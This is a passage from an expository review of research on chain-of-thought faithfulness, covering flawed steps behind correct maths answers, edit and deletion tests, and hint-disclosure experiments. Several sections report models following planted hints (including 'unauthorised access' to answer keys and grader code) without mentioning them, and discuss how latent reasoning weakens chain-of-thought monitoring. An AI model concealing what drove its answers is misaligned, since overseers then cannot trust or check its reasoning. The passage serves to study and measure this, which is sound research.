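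Even those are noisy. The lower end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters said so, and the upper end counts it if either did. For the best model the lower end is zero, so the raters never both marked the same solution as flawed. Across all solutions with right answers, they agreed on 87% of labels, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training data, which included many wrong answers, kappa for finding the first wrong step was 0.915, partly because the researchers had removed the least consistent annotators. The researchers suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while a wrong step in a solution with a right answer can be subtle.

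The paper's appendix gives five randomly chosen examples of a right answer with a step that an annotator marked wrong, and they show how mixed the category is. All five come from the training method used for the first model in the table. In one, the annotator objected to a blank line, and Uesato and colleagues disagree with the objection. In another, the marked step correctly says that 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6, but the calculator's output beside it reads 6.00000000000001.

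The other three have real errors. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 65. The model wrongly adds up his sales to 55 and subtracts that from 120 to get 65. It then treats the 65 as his sales and subtracts again, so the two errors cancel and it reaches the correct shortfall of 55. In a problem about a leaking boat, the model writes that the boat took on 1.6 litres, then gives the correct final answer of 16. In a problem about a class with 30 boys, the model writes several times that there are 3 boys, then multiplies 3 by 30 to get the number of girls. In the last two problems, the model appears to correct its error without writing down the correction.

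Uesato and colleagues also found a reason why correct answers usually come with correct steps in arithmetic. They trained one reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions at each step matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer, but warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

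A year later, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) used the same definition of trace error in *GRACE: Discriminator-Guided Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which is unrelated to the *GRACE* of Pham and colleagues. A small second model scored candidate next steps as the main model wrote. On 200 GSM8K problems, human-judged trace error fell from 9.0% (18 solutions) to 5.0% (10 solutions).

All these rates are for grade-school problems. On harder ones, as the *ProcessBench* results showed, wrong steps under right answers are much more common.

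### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such cases on competition mathematics. Their main subject was a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, which they had trained with a reward for right final answers and nothing else. Human annotators found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 of its right answers, or 38%. They sorted the flaws into six types:

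| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after a confused passage that does not lead to it | 21 |
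| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |

More than half of these are gaps in rigour (preconditions, overgeneralisation and assumptions). A pupil who spots a pattern in three cases and trusts it has reasoned incompletely, but the pattern did lead to the answer. Whether that counts as a wrong step depends on whether the grader wants a proof. Miracle steps are a bigger problem for premise 2, because nothing in the text leads to the answer. In one example, the model solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827 and on the next line writes the correct answer, *x* = 73. The baker's solution makes a smaller jump of the same kind, from 81 to 72.

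Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer. To test this, they made it answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems whose solutions contained miracle steps and 63% for those whose solutions had other kinds of flaw. They argue that the problems are too hard to solve without working and have too many possible answers to guess. On AIME, for example, answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. They conclude that the model probably memorised many answers from its training data.

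The test doesn't establish memorisation, though it is a reasonable explanation. Having an answer among 64 candidates is much weaker than knowing it, and a model that had partly worked out the problem internally would also do better than chance. For one problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like approximate calculation than recall. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation.

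To address this, the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward for the final answer with a score for the reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, designed to accept any valid method, and the researchers trained a smaller model to apply the rubrics. They then gave each model being compared 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The model trained with the answer-only reward solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained with rubrics solved 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed reasoning.

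Gemini wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so its reliability matters. It caught 295 of the 304 flawed rationales that people had identified across the two models, but rejected 93 of the 555 that people had accepted. It treated the two models about equally. People found flawed reasoning in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers, or 33%, compared with 38% before. This suggests a smaller improvement than the drop in miracle steps does. The rubric-trained model may have been solving harder problems, where flaws are more likely, but in this sample the rubrics seem to have changed the kind of flaw more than how often flaws occurred.

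Larger models make similar mistakes. Mang and colleagues assembled a challenge set of 32 questions, gave each model one attempt per question, and had people grade the responses. The graders found flawed solutions in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

The researchers included a question only if the small Qwen model had answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts and every one of those right answers had flawed reasoning behind it. The set therefore consists of problems with a known shortcut to the right answer, so these figures give little indication of how often models such as GPT-5 take one on ordinary problems. Many of the flaws were omissions. On a question about the 2023rd row of a triangle of numbers, two models noticed that a quantity repeated and assumed without proof that it would continue to. The figure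 for o4-mini may be too high, because its answers were so terse that the annotators sometimes could not tell whether it had skipped a step or merely not written it down.

### Wrong steps that lead nowhere

Reasoning models complicate the count further, because they write down attempts that they later drop. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced wrong steps in 1,260 rationales from five models. They had Gemini models divide each rationale into steps and link each step to the later steps that build on it. For the problems from AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, a judge model also marked the wrong steps. They classed a wrong step as unused if no chain of links led from it to a final answer, neglected if a chain led to a right answer, and faithful if a chain led to a wrong one.

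Averaged over the three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and the two tests (AIME and GPQA), 79.6% of wrong steps were unused, 6.0% were neglected and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model, only 34% of wrong steps on AIME and 39% on GPQA were unused, so its errors more often contributed to an answer. In DeepSeek-V3, the other non-reasoning model, 29% were unused on GPQA but 90% on AIME.

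The finding that most errors are unused looks solid. The researchers checked 30 unused steps by hand and found that the program had missed a link in only 10% of them. The model had moved to another strategy in 40% and explicitly corrected the error in a third. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's AIME rationales, the unused share barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. The neglected share, the closest thing to a count of silent corrections, is much less certain, because it rose from 3.7% to 9.2% with the same change of annotator. People who reviewed 153 of the steps that the judge model had marked wrong also considered about a fifth of them correct.

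The judge marked an average of about 15 wrong steps per rationale in DeepSeek-R1's work on GPQA, and about 7 on AIME. Even if some of those marks were mistaken, a rule that fails a solution at its first wrong step would fail a large share of R1's solutions, including many whose final argument was sound. It would penalise a model for trying an approach and rejecting it, and favour one that wrote down only its last attempt.

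Corrections are often a sign of good work. Lee and colleagues looked at cases where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step. The original steps were right 64% of the time and the corrected versions 84%, and 20% of the corrected versions fed into a right final answer, against 5% of the originals. A fairer rule would fail a solution only if the final answer depends on a wrong step, directly or through other steps. In the baker problem, the solution with "6 × 12 is 62. Wait, it's 72" would pass, and the one with 62 and 35 would still fail. The solution that jumps from 81 to 72 would also pass, because nothing builds on the 81, unless the grader also checks where the 72 came from.

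### Two readings of a wrong step

When a wrong step precedes a right answer, the model may have computed something it did not write, or it may have recorded an attempt that it later abandoned. An abandoned attempt does not count against the rationale, because the text can still be an accurate record of a search that included a dead end. Unwritten computation is a bigger problem for a grader. If the model could get from 81 to 72 without writing anything, it might also have been able to get to 3 without the other lines, and their correctness would then be weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

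When a long rationale contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer, the default assumption should be that the step belongs to an abandoned attempt. In the reasoning models, unused steps outnumber neglected ones by about thirteen to one, although this ratio includes rationales that ended in a wrong answer. Short GSM8K solutions have little room for abandoned attempts, so a wrong step in a solution with a right answer is more likely to reflect a silent correction, two errors that cancel, or a disagreement between raters, as in the five examples from Uesato and colleagues.

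Readers can't settle an individual case from the text alone. "Unused" means that no later sentence appears to build on the step, but the network may still have used it. In two of the models, Lee and colleagues measured one step's influence on another by blocking the model's attention to the earlier step and recording how much the probabilities of the words in the later step changed. This measure predicted their links hardly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did. Either the measure is crude or the model doesn't follow the structure a reader sees in the text, and the comparison doesn't show which.

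A more direct approach is to insert an error deliberately. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cut a rationale off at a chosen point, added a copying or calculation error, and let the model continue to a final answer. Knowing where the error was made it possible to check whether the model recovered and whether the recovery appeared in the text.

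## Faithfulness as dependence of the answer on the steps

Inserting an error is also the simplest test of premise 2, that the answer depended on the written steps. In the baker's problem, a grader can stop the model after its first step, change "6 × 12 = 72" to "6 × 12 = 81" and let it continue. A model that uses the text will write 81 − 45 = 36, then 36 ÷ 9 = 4, and answer 4 bags, while one that ignores the text will answer 3.

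To put this exactly, let *x* be the question, *r* the rationale as the model wrote it, *r*′ the edited version and *a* the model's original answer. Then

effect of the edit = P(*a* | *x*, *r*) − P(*a* | *x*, *r*′)

where P(*a* | *x*, *r*) is the probability that the model answers *a* when its input is *x* followed by *r*. If the model answers 3 in 95% of runs after the original text and in 10% after the edited text, the effect is 0.85, and the answer depends heavily on that step. Most experiments use a cruder version. They run the model once on each text and count how often the answer changes.

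To show that the model reasoned from the edited step, the new answer should be the one the edited text implies, which here is 4. If the model answers 7, the edit may only have disrupted its output. Most published measures count any change in the answer, whether or not the edited text implies the new one.

A model can also use written steps it doesn't need. It may be able to work out 3 without writing anything, but once "27 ÷ 9 = 3" is in its input, it may copy the 3. Planting an 81 tests whether the model uses the steps, while deleting steps or asking for the answer alone mainly tests whether it needs them.

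### Four edits from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of edits that later researchers have kept using. Lanham and colleagues mainly tested a dialogue model with 175 billion parameters, which was much weaker than current models, so its scores are only of historical interest. They gave it eight multiple-choice tests, sampled 100 rationales per question and split each rationale into sentences, four on average. The test closest to GSM8K, which they did not use, was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

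| Edit | The baker's text after the edit | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | "6 × 12 = 72." The model must answer at once | Whether the later steps changed the answer |
| Inserting a mistake | "6 × 12 = 81." The model writes the rest | Whether the answer follows the text |
| Filler | A row of dots in place of the steps | Whether extra forward passes alone help |
| Paraphrase | "Six trays of twelve make 72 rolls." The model writes the rest | Whether the exact wording matters |

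For the first two edits, Lanham and colleagues reduced the results to one number, the area over the curve. Suppose they cut many three-step solutions to the baker's problem after zero, one, two and three steps, and the answer matches the one after the full text in 20%, 30%, 70% and 100% of cases. The shares that do not match are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With straight lines between these points, the area between the curve and the 100% line is

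(0.75 + 0.50 + 0.15) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.47

A model scores 0 if its answer never changes, no matter how early its reasoning is cut off. The researchers calculated an area for each reasoning length and averaged the areas, giving more weight to common lengths. In the test that inserts mistakes, the horizontal axis is the share of the reasoning before the mistake.

The areas varied widely between tests. Four of the eight show the range:

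| Test | Area, cutting short | Area, inserted mistake | Accuracy without and with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

On AQuA, writing the steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on ARC Easy and two other science tests. The areas did not correspond to how much the steps improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest area, although the steps raised accuracy by only about one point. On HellaSwag the steps made the answers worse, so an answer can evidently depend on steps that mislead the model.

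On all eight tests, the area was larger for inserting mistakes than for cutting the reasoning short. The two areas are not strictly comparable because their horizontal axes differ, but we would expect this pattern from a model that uses text it doesn't need. One AQuA question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, and the correct working was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After an inserted mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

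Filler did not raise accuracy on any of the tests, and Wei and colleagues had found the same with dots. Paraphrasing the steps left accuracy about the same. So for this model, the benefit of the steps did not come from the extra forward passes alone or from the particular wording.

### Model size and the accuracy objection

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computing time, they replaced the areas with a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written steps. They took a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness. Across models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, answers depended most on the steps at 13 billion and less at larger sizes. They concluded that a model produces faithful reasoning only if it is capable enough for the task but not too capable.

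Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison on openly available models. They found a similar pattern in two families, with the turning point at about 1 billion parameters for Pythia and below 7 billion for Llama 2. They also cautioned that a high share of matching answers may just reflect accuracy. A model that can solve the baker's problem both with and without steps answers 3 both times, because that is the only right answer.

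A weak model can also give matching answers because it favours one option, such as always choosing "A". To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the share by a second one:

normalised score = (share of questions with the same answer with and without steps) ÷ (share with the same letter after a reshuffle of the options)

The model gives both answers in the second share without written steps. Before the correction, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy across models and tests (*R*² = 0.025, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line). After it, *R*² was 0.74. Because of this strong correlation, Bentham and colleagues doubted that the measure captures faithfulness at all.

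Some of that correlation may come from the correction itself. If a model always chooses "A", its answers always match and reshuffling the options never changes its letter, so its score is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. If a model is always right on questions with four options, its answers also always match, but the right answer keeps its letter after a reshuffle only a quarter of the time, so its score is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The accurate model looks four times as unfaithful, even though neither model's answers depend on the steps.

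The basic objection does not depend on the correlation. Comparing a model's answers with and without steps measures how much the model needs the steps, and a more capable model needs them less. This is a real finding about large models, but it does not show that they ignore the steps once they have written them.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

In 2026, two researchers applied a similar idea to 16 recent models and to GSM8K itself. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked each model to solve a problem step by step and split the response into sentences. They then gave the model the problem again with one sentence missing, and again with only one sentence present. From the answers they calculated

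necessity = (sentences whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (all sentences)

sufficiency = (sentences that alone give the original answer) ÷ (all sentences)

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose that removing "27 ÷ 9 = 3" changes the answer, removing either of the baker's other two steps does not, and two of the three steps are each enough alone to recover the answer. Necessity is then 1/3, sufficiency is 2/3, and the score is 1/3 × (1 − 2/3), or about 0.11. A score near 1 means that nearly every step changes the answer when removed and almost none is enough alone to recover it.

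The GSM8K results split the models sharply:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (reasoning model) | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 0.084 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 0.002 |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguished three modes by combining necessity with the accuracy a model gains from writing steps instead of answering directly. In "genuine reasoning", the steps raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and necessity is above 20%. In "scaffolding", the accuracy gain also exceeds 20 points, but necessity is low. They interpret this as the structure of the text helping while its content does not. In "decoration", the steps add little accuracy and necessity is low.

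They found no case of high necessity without a gain in accuracy, and argued that this supports the scheme because steps that matter must help. The 2023 HellaSwag result suggests otherwise, since the steps there affected the model's answers but lowered its accuracy.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting "6 × 12 = 72" from the baker's solution removes very little, because the next line, "72 − 45 = 27", still contains the 72. Deleting that next line instead leaves "27 ÷ 9 = 3", which contains the answer. A model that uses every line could therefore still have a necessity near zero. The test also repeats the question, so a capable model can recalculate anything that is missing. GPT-5.4's necessity of 8.8% shows that it rarely needs any one sentence, but doesn't show that it ignores them.

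The same problem affects the scaffolding category. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points on GSM8K from writing steps, but the necessity of those steps was 3.6%. The content of the steps may well have mattered, with most of the numbers appearing more than once.

Basu and Chakraborty anticipated this objection and tried to rule it out with a bound. If a text contains *k* independent routes to the answer, they argued, removing one sentence disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so

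necessity ≤ 1/*k*, and therefore *k* ≤ 1/necessity

On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1%. For this value, the inequality gives at most 1,000 separate routes to the answer, but it was misread as showing that the model would need at least 1,000, which is absurd. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero. If either gives the answer alone, no single deletion that leaves one of them intact can change it.

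The choice of problems also affected the results. On arithmetic problems that Basu and Chakraborty constructed, each with three or four chained operations, necessity was 43% for GPT-OSS-120B and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 11% and 4% on GSM8K. They suggest that GPT-OSS takes a shortcut on GSM8K but works through the new problems. Another possible explanation is that the solutions to the new problems repeated fewer of their numbers, and necessity alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

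### Which text the edits reached

The high figures have a different problem. o4-mini does its main reasoning in text that OpenAI does not include in the response, and then writes a visible solution. Basu and Chakraborty edited the responses they received and do not report having access to the hidden text, so their 87.5% is at best a result about the visible solution. They also put the remaining sentences in a new prompt with the question, which let o4-mini reason again in hidden text before answering. A model that solves most GSM8K problems unaided should recover the answer whichever sentences are removed, so the measured necessity of its steps should be low.

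The results on film reviews suggest that something went wrong. Only two answers are possible, so a model that guessed at random would change its answer half the time. o4-mini changed its answer in 88.3% of deletions and in 91% of trials that shuffled the sentences. When it had the review and one of its own sentences, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. It is hard to believe that the model nearly always reversed its judgement of a review it could still read.

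More likely, many runs produced no readable answer and the program counted each of these as a change. The hidden reasoning might have used up the permitted length, for instance, or a content filter might have blocked the reply. Another test of o4-mini used GSM8K instead of film reviews to avoid such a filter. One error of this kind had already been found in a test that sorts news articles by topic, where a faulty program for reading the answers gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73% and the corrected program gave 3.5%.

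The same doubt applies to DeepSeek-R1-32B's result on GSM8K, because the model recovered its answer from the question and one correct sentence only 5.7% of the time. It also applies to the main example of scaffolding, Kimi-K2.5, which appeared to gain 94 points on GSM8K from writing steps because it scored only 2% when asked to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty tried three formats for the direct question to rule out a formatting problem, and Kimi scored 0% on film reviews in all three. Guessing would give about 50%, so 0% suggests missing answers more than an inability to judge reviews without writing steps.

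The gap between o4-mini's 88% and GPT-5.4's 9% is therefore poor evidence that one model uses its steps and the other doesn't. A convincing test would edit the hidden reasoning itself, count missing answers separately and check whether the new answer follows from the edited text.

### Planting a whole argument

Outsiders can edit an open model's reasoning directly because they control everything the model reads. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a flawed argument at the start of the reasoning section in 12 open reasoning models and let each model continue. With closed models, they ran into safeguards against such editing. When they supplied the argument in a conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's writing. This is another reason to be cautious about tests that paste a model's steps into a new prompt.

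The benchmark contains 7,186 problems in seven tasks. The 1,029 mathematics problems come from GSM8K and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, each meant to lead to one particular wrong answer. The test then has two conditions:

- **Stance consistency.** The reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or a later part identifies what was wrong in an earlier part.
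- **Causal influence.** After the planted argument, the conclusion of either the model's reasoning or its answer differs from the one it reached without it.

Let *o* be the normal output and *o*′ the output after the planted argument. Write *χ* = 1 for a consistent output and *κ* = 1 if there was causal influence, and 0 otherwise. The model counts as faithful on a problem if

*χ*(*o*) × *χ*(*o*′) × *κ*(*o*, *o*′) = 1

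Han and colleagues apply the test only where the planted argument and the model's normal reasoning lead to different conclusions, since otherwise an unchanged answer would not show whether the model had used the planted argument.

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent, and mathematics and code had the most failures. Suppose a model normally answers 3 to the baker's problem, and the planted argument contains the 81 and concludes that there are 4 bags. It could respond in several ways:

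| The model's response | *χ*(*o*′) | *κ* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers 4 | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Argues for 4, then answers 3 without comment | 0 | 1 | Unfaithful |
| Writes "6 × 12 is 72, not 81" and answers 3 | 1 | 0 | Unfaithful |

A model that argues for 4 and answers 3 clearly violates premise 2, and its behavior resembles the silent corrections that graders find in ordinary solutions. But a model that finds the planted error and openly corrects it also counts as a failure, even though it must have used the text to find the error. This kind of recovery counts in a model's favor in other tests. It should be especially common in arithmetic, where a model can easily check each step, so some of the failures in mathematics may be good work. The 49.7% is the failure rate on a strict combined test, not the share of answers that ignored the reasoning.

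The two conditions make the test less vulnerable to the objection about accuracy. A model can't fail just because it would have solved the problem without steps, since the test depends on what it does with an argument it has been given. Han and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness once they controlled for the model and the task.

### Removing a step from the weights

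Deleting "6 × 12 = 72" from the text leaves that fact in the model's weights. Basu and Chakraborty describe an alternative from Tutek and colleagues (2025), who train the model further so that it unlearns the content of one step, then check whether its answer changes. If the answer is still 3 after this training, either the model reached it in some other way or the unlearning was incomplete.

This tests something slightly different from dependence on the text. A model might multiply, subtract and divide in its forward passes, reach 3, and only then write three lines describing what it did. Planting an 81 in those lines would not change the answer, because the answer does not depend on the text. Unlearning the product would change it, because the written step matches one the model used. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that a rationale written after the model has reached its conclusion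 can still be faithful. Dependence is strong evidence that the steps are part of the process, but a lack of dependence doesn't prove that they misdescribe it.

Unlearning requires access to the weights, which rules out most closed models. It may also remove more than the intended fact. A model that has unlearned 6 × 12 could get the baker's problem wrong because its arithmetic is damaged in general. Researchers need to test the model on unrelated problems to tell whether the error comes from general damage or from the loss of that one fact.

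### Settling on an answer early

If a model has fixed its answer before it writes the steps, the steps cannot have produced the answer. Cutting a rationale short gives some evidence of this, because if the model gives the same answer with no steps as with all of them, that answer was available from the start. More direct evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes inside each forward pass. Basu and Chakraborty cite Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and Akhiyarov (2026), who trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on activations and found that models encoded decisions before generating any reasoning.

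A model may still change its answer after a probe has detected it. For example, a probe might detect a 3 before the first line about the rolls, but the model might still change to 4 if an 81 appeared in the text. To show that the steps had no effect, researchers would have to edit the steps as well as probe the model, and find that the answer stayed the same.

Basu and Chakraborty also looked for early decisions, using 15 GSM8K problems and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. At each of its 28 layers, they translated the internal state into the word the model would predict if the pass ended there. The prediction stopped changing at layer 7, and they concluded that the model commits to an answer a quarter of the way through. But the layers are stages within a single forward pass, so layer 7 doesn't correspond to a point in the written text. When the model produces the answer, its input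 already includes the whole rationale, which might end in "27 ÷ 9 = 3". An early layer could take the 3 from that text, in which case the answer would depend on the written steps even though the prediction settled early.

They also compared how much attention models paid to their own steps in the original order and in a shuffled order. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed no difference on GSM8K, which suggests that it was not following the content. Yet its necessity on GSM8K was 55%. Removing a sentence can apparently change the answer of a model that barely follows its steps, so even a high necessity needs support from other evidence.

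### Answers without written steps

The need for written steps also depends on how much a model can do in its forward passes. The model that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 to answer GSM8K problems directly got very few right, but models have since become much better at this. Without writing any steps, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 can answer about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes, and the length of question they can handle, measured by the time a person needs, has doubled about once a year since 2019. Most adults would need less than three minutes for the baker's problem.

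Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied where the ability to reason without written steps comes from. One factor was lower perplexity in the base model, the model before later training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Some changes to the architecture also improved the ability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and gives looped transformers as an example of a change in architecture that can add to the effect. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, so it can do more computation before it writes anything.

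Because better prediction is a central aim of training, models will probably need written steps for fewer and fewer easy problems. Some models still need them on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points from writing steps, so it failed on more than half of the problems when it had to answer directly. But when a stronger model gets a problem right with or without written steps, flawless steps are weak evidence of how it reached the answer, and deleting one will seldom reveal anything.

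A grader can partly avoid this problem by first asking the model several times for the answer alone. If the model usually fails without steps and succeeds with them, writing the steps made a difference. The grader can then replace the steps with a row of dots of the same length to check whether their content made that difference. If the model succeeds either way, the grader has to plant an 81 in the steps and see whether the answer becomes 4. Harder problems suit both checks better, since the model is less likely to be able to reach the answer another way.

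## Influences that the rationale leaves out

An answer can depend on every written step while the rationale leaves out what shaped those steps. Suppose the baker's problem comes with a note giving the answer as 4. The model writes "72 − 45 = 36", then "36 ÷ 9 = 4", and answers 4. Changing the 36 would change the answer, so premise 2 holds. Premise 3 fails because the note probably explains the subtraction error, and the rationale never mentions the note.

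### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions by planting the note themselves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question plainly and record the answer, here 3.
2. Ask again with the note in the prompt.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to the one in the note, 4.
4. Check whether the rationale mentions the note.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (rationales that mention the hint) ÷ (answers that moved to the hint)

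If the model reads the note and still answers 3, there is no influence to disclose, so the case doesn't count.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. They tried these cues on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because they are difficult for language models. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote rationales that supported the wrong answers without mentioning the cue.

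Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual mark on one option, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, grading code that revealed the expected answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints were right and others wrong.

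Models sometimes change their answers between runs for no particular reason, and a few of these changes will land on the hinted option by luck. Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Let *p* be the share of answers that move to the hinted option, *q* the share that move to some other option, and *n* the number of options. If chance moves spread evenly, about *q* ÷ (*n* − 2) of the answers reach the hint by chance, and

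corrected rate = observed rate ÷ (1 − *q* ÷ ((*n* − 2) × *p*))

With four options, *p* = 20% and *q* = 8%, chance accounts for 4 of the 20 points. An observed disclosure rate of 24% then becomes 24% ÷ 0.8 = 30%. The assumption of an even spread is doubtful when the hint is right, because a model that retries a question is more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For "unauthorised access" hints, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. Rationales that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. Some researchers argue that omitting a hint makes a rationale incomplete rather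 than unfaithful, but premise 3 fails either way.

### Twelve more models and two ways of judging

The low figures for those two models do not hold for reasoning models in general. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, with hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Excluding a sixth hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that they disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

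Young also graded the same rationales with a two-stage method. A program first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and counted any match as disclosure. Three other judge models then voted on the rationales without a match. The table adapts the five hints to the baker's problem.

| Hint | What the prompt would contain | Disclosure, Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, two-stage method |
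|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose 4 in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is 4 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list 4 as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects 4 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Somebody broke into the answer key and found 4 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and Sonnet 4 differ most on the professor hint. Nearly every rationale contained a phrase about an expert, but Sonnet 4 was instructed to count a hint only if the reasoning relied on it. A model can write that a professor favours 4, say it will check for itself, and then argue for 4. The phrase search counts that as disclosure, while a strict judge may not. The strict reading is closer to what premise 3 requires, since a decisive factor should appear in the rationale as a reason and not just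 as a remark. But under that reading the judge must also work out what the answer relied on, which may not be possible from the text alone.

Both methods found that models disclosed the grader and the stolen key more often than their own supposed earlier answer. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to discuss cheating openly, and that admitting they deferred to an expert or an earlier answer conflicts with their training to reason independently. The experiment did not test either explanation.

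In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints it followed, compared with 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about the stolen key told the model to use the information. All of them were also wrong, and models tend to disclose wrong hints more often than right ones. When judging the same R1 rationales, Claude 3 Opus finds far fewer disclosures than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 does, and its figure is close to the original 39%. Both rates therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as on R1.

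A keyword search also found words related to the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final reply in about 28.6%, averaged over the 12 models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but final replies are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, so the models may have just condensed it. In either case, a grader who sees only the reply will miss most of the disclosures.

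### Hints that take work to use

A model can easily use the note about 4 bags without writing anything, because it only has to copy a number. A hint could instead give the answer as the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 9, which is also 4. A model that can't do this calculation in its forward passes has to write some of it down, where a reader can see it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Google's Gemini models and found that the models rarely used such hints without showing it in their written reasoning.

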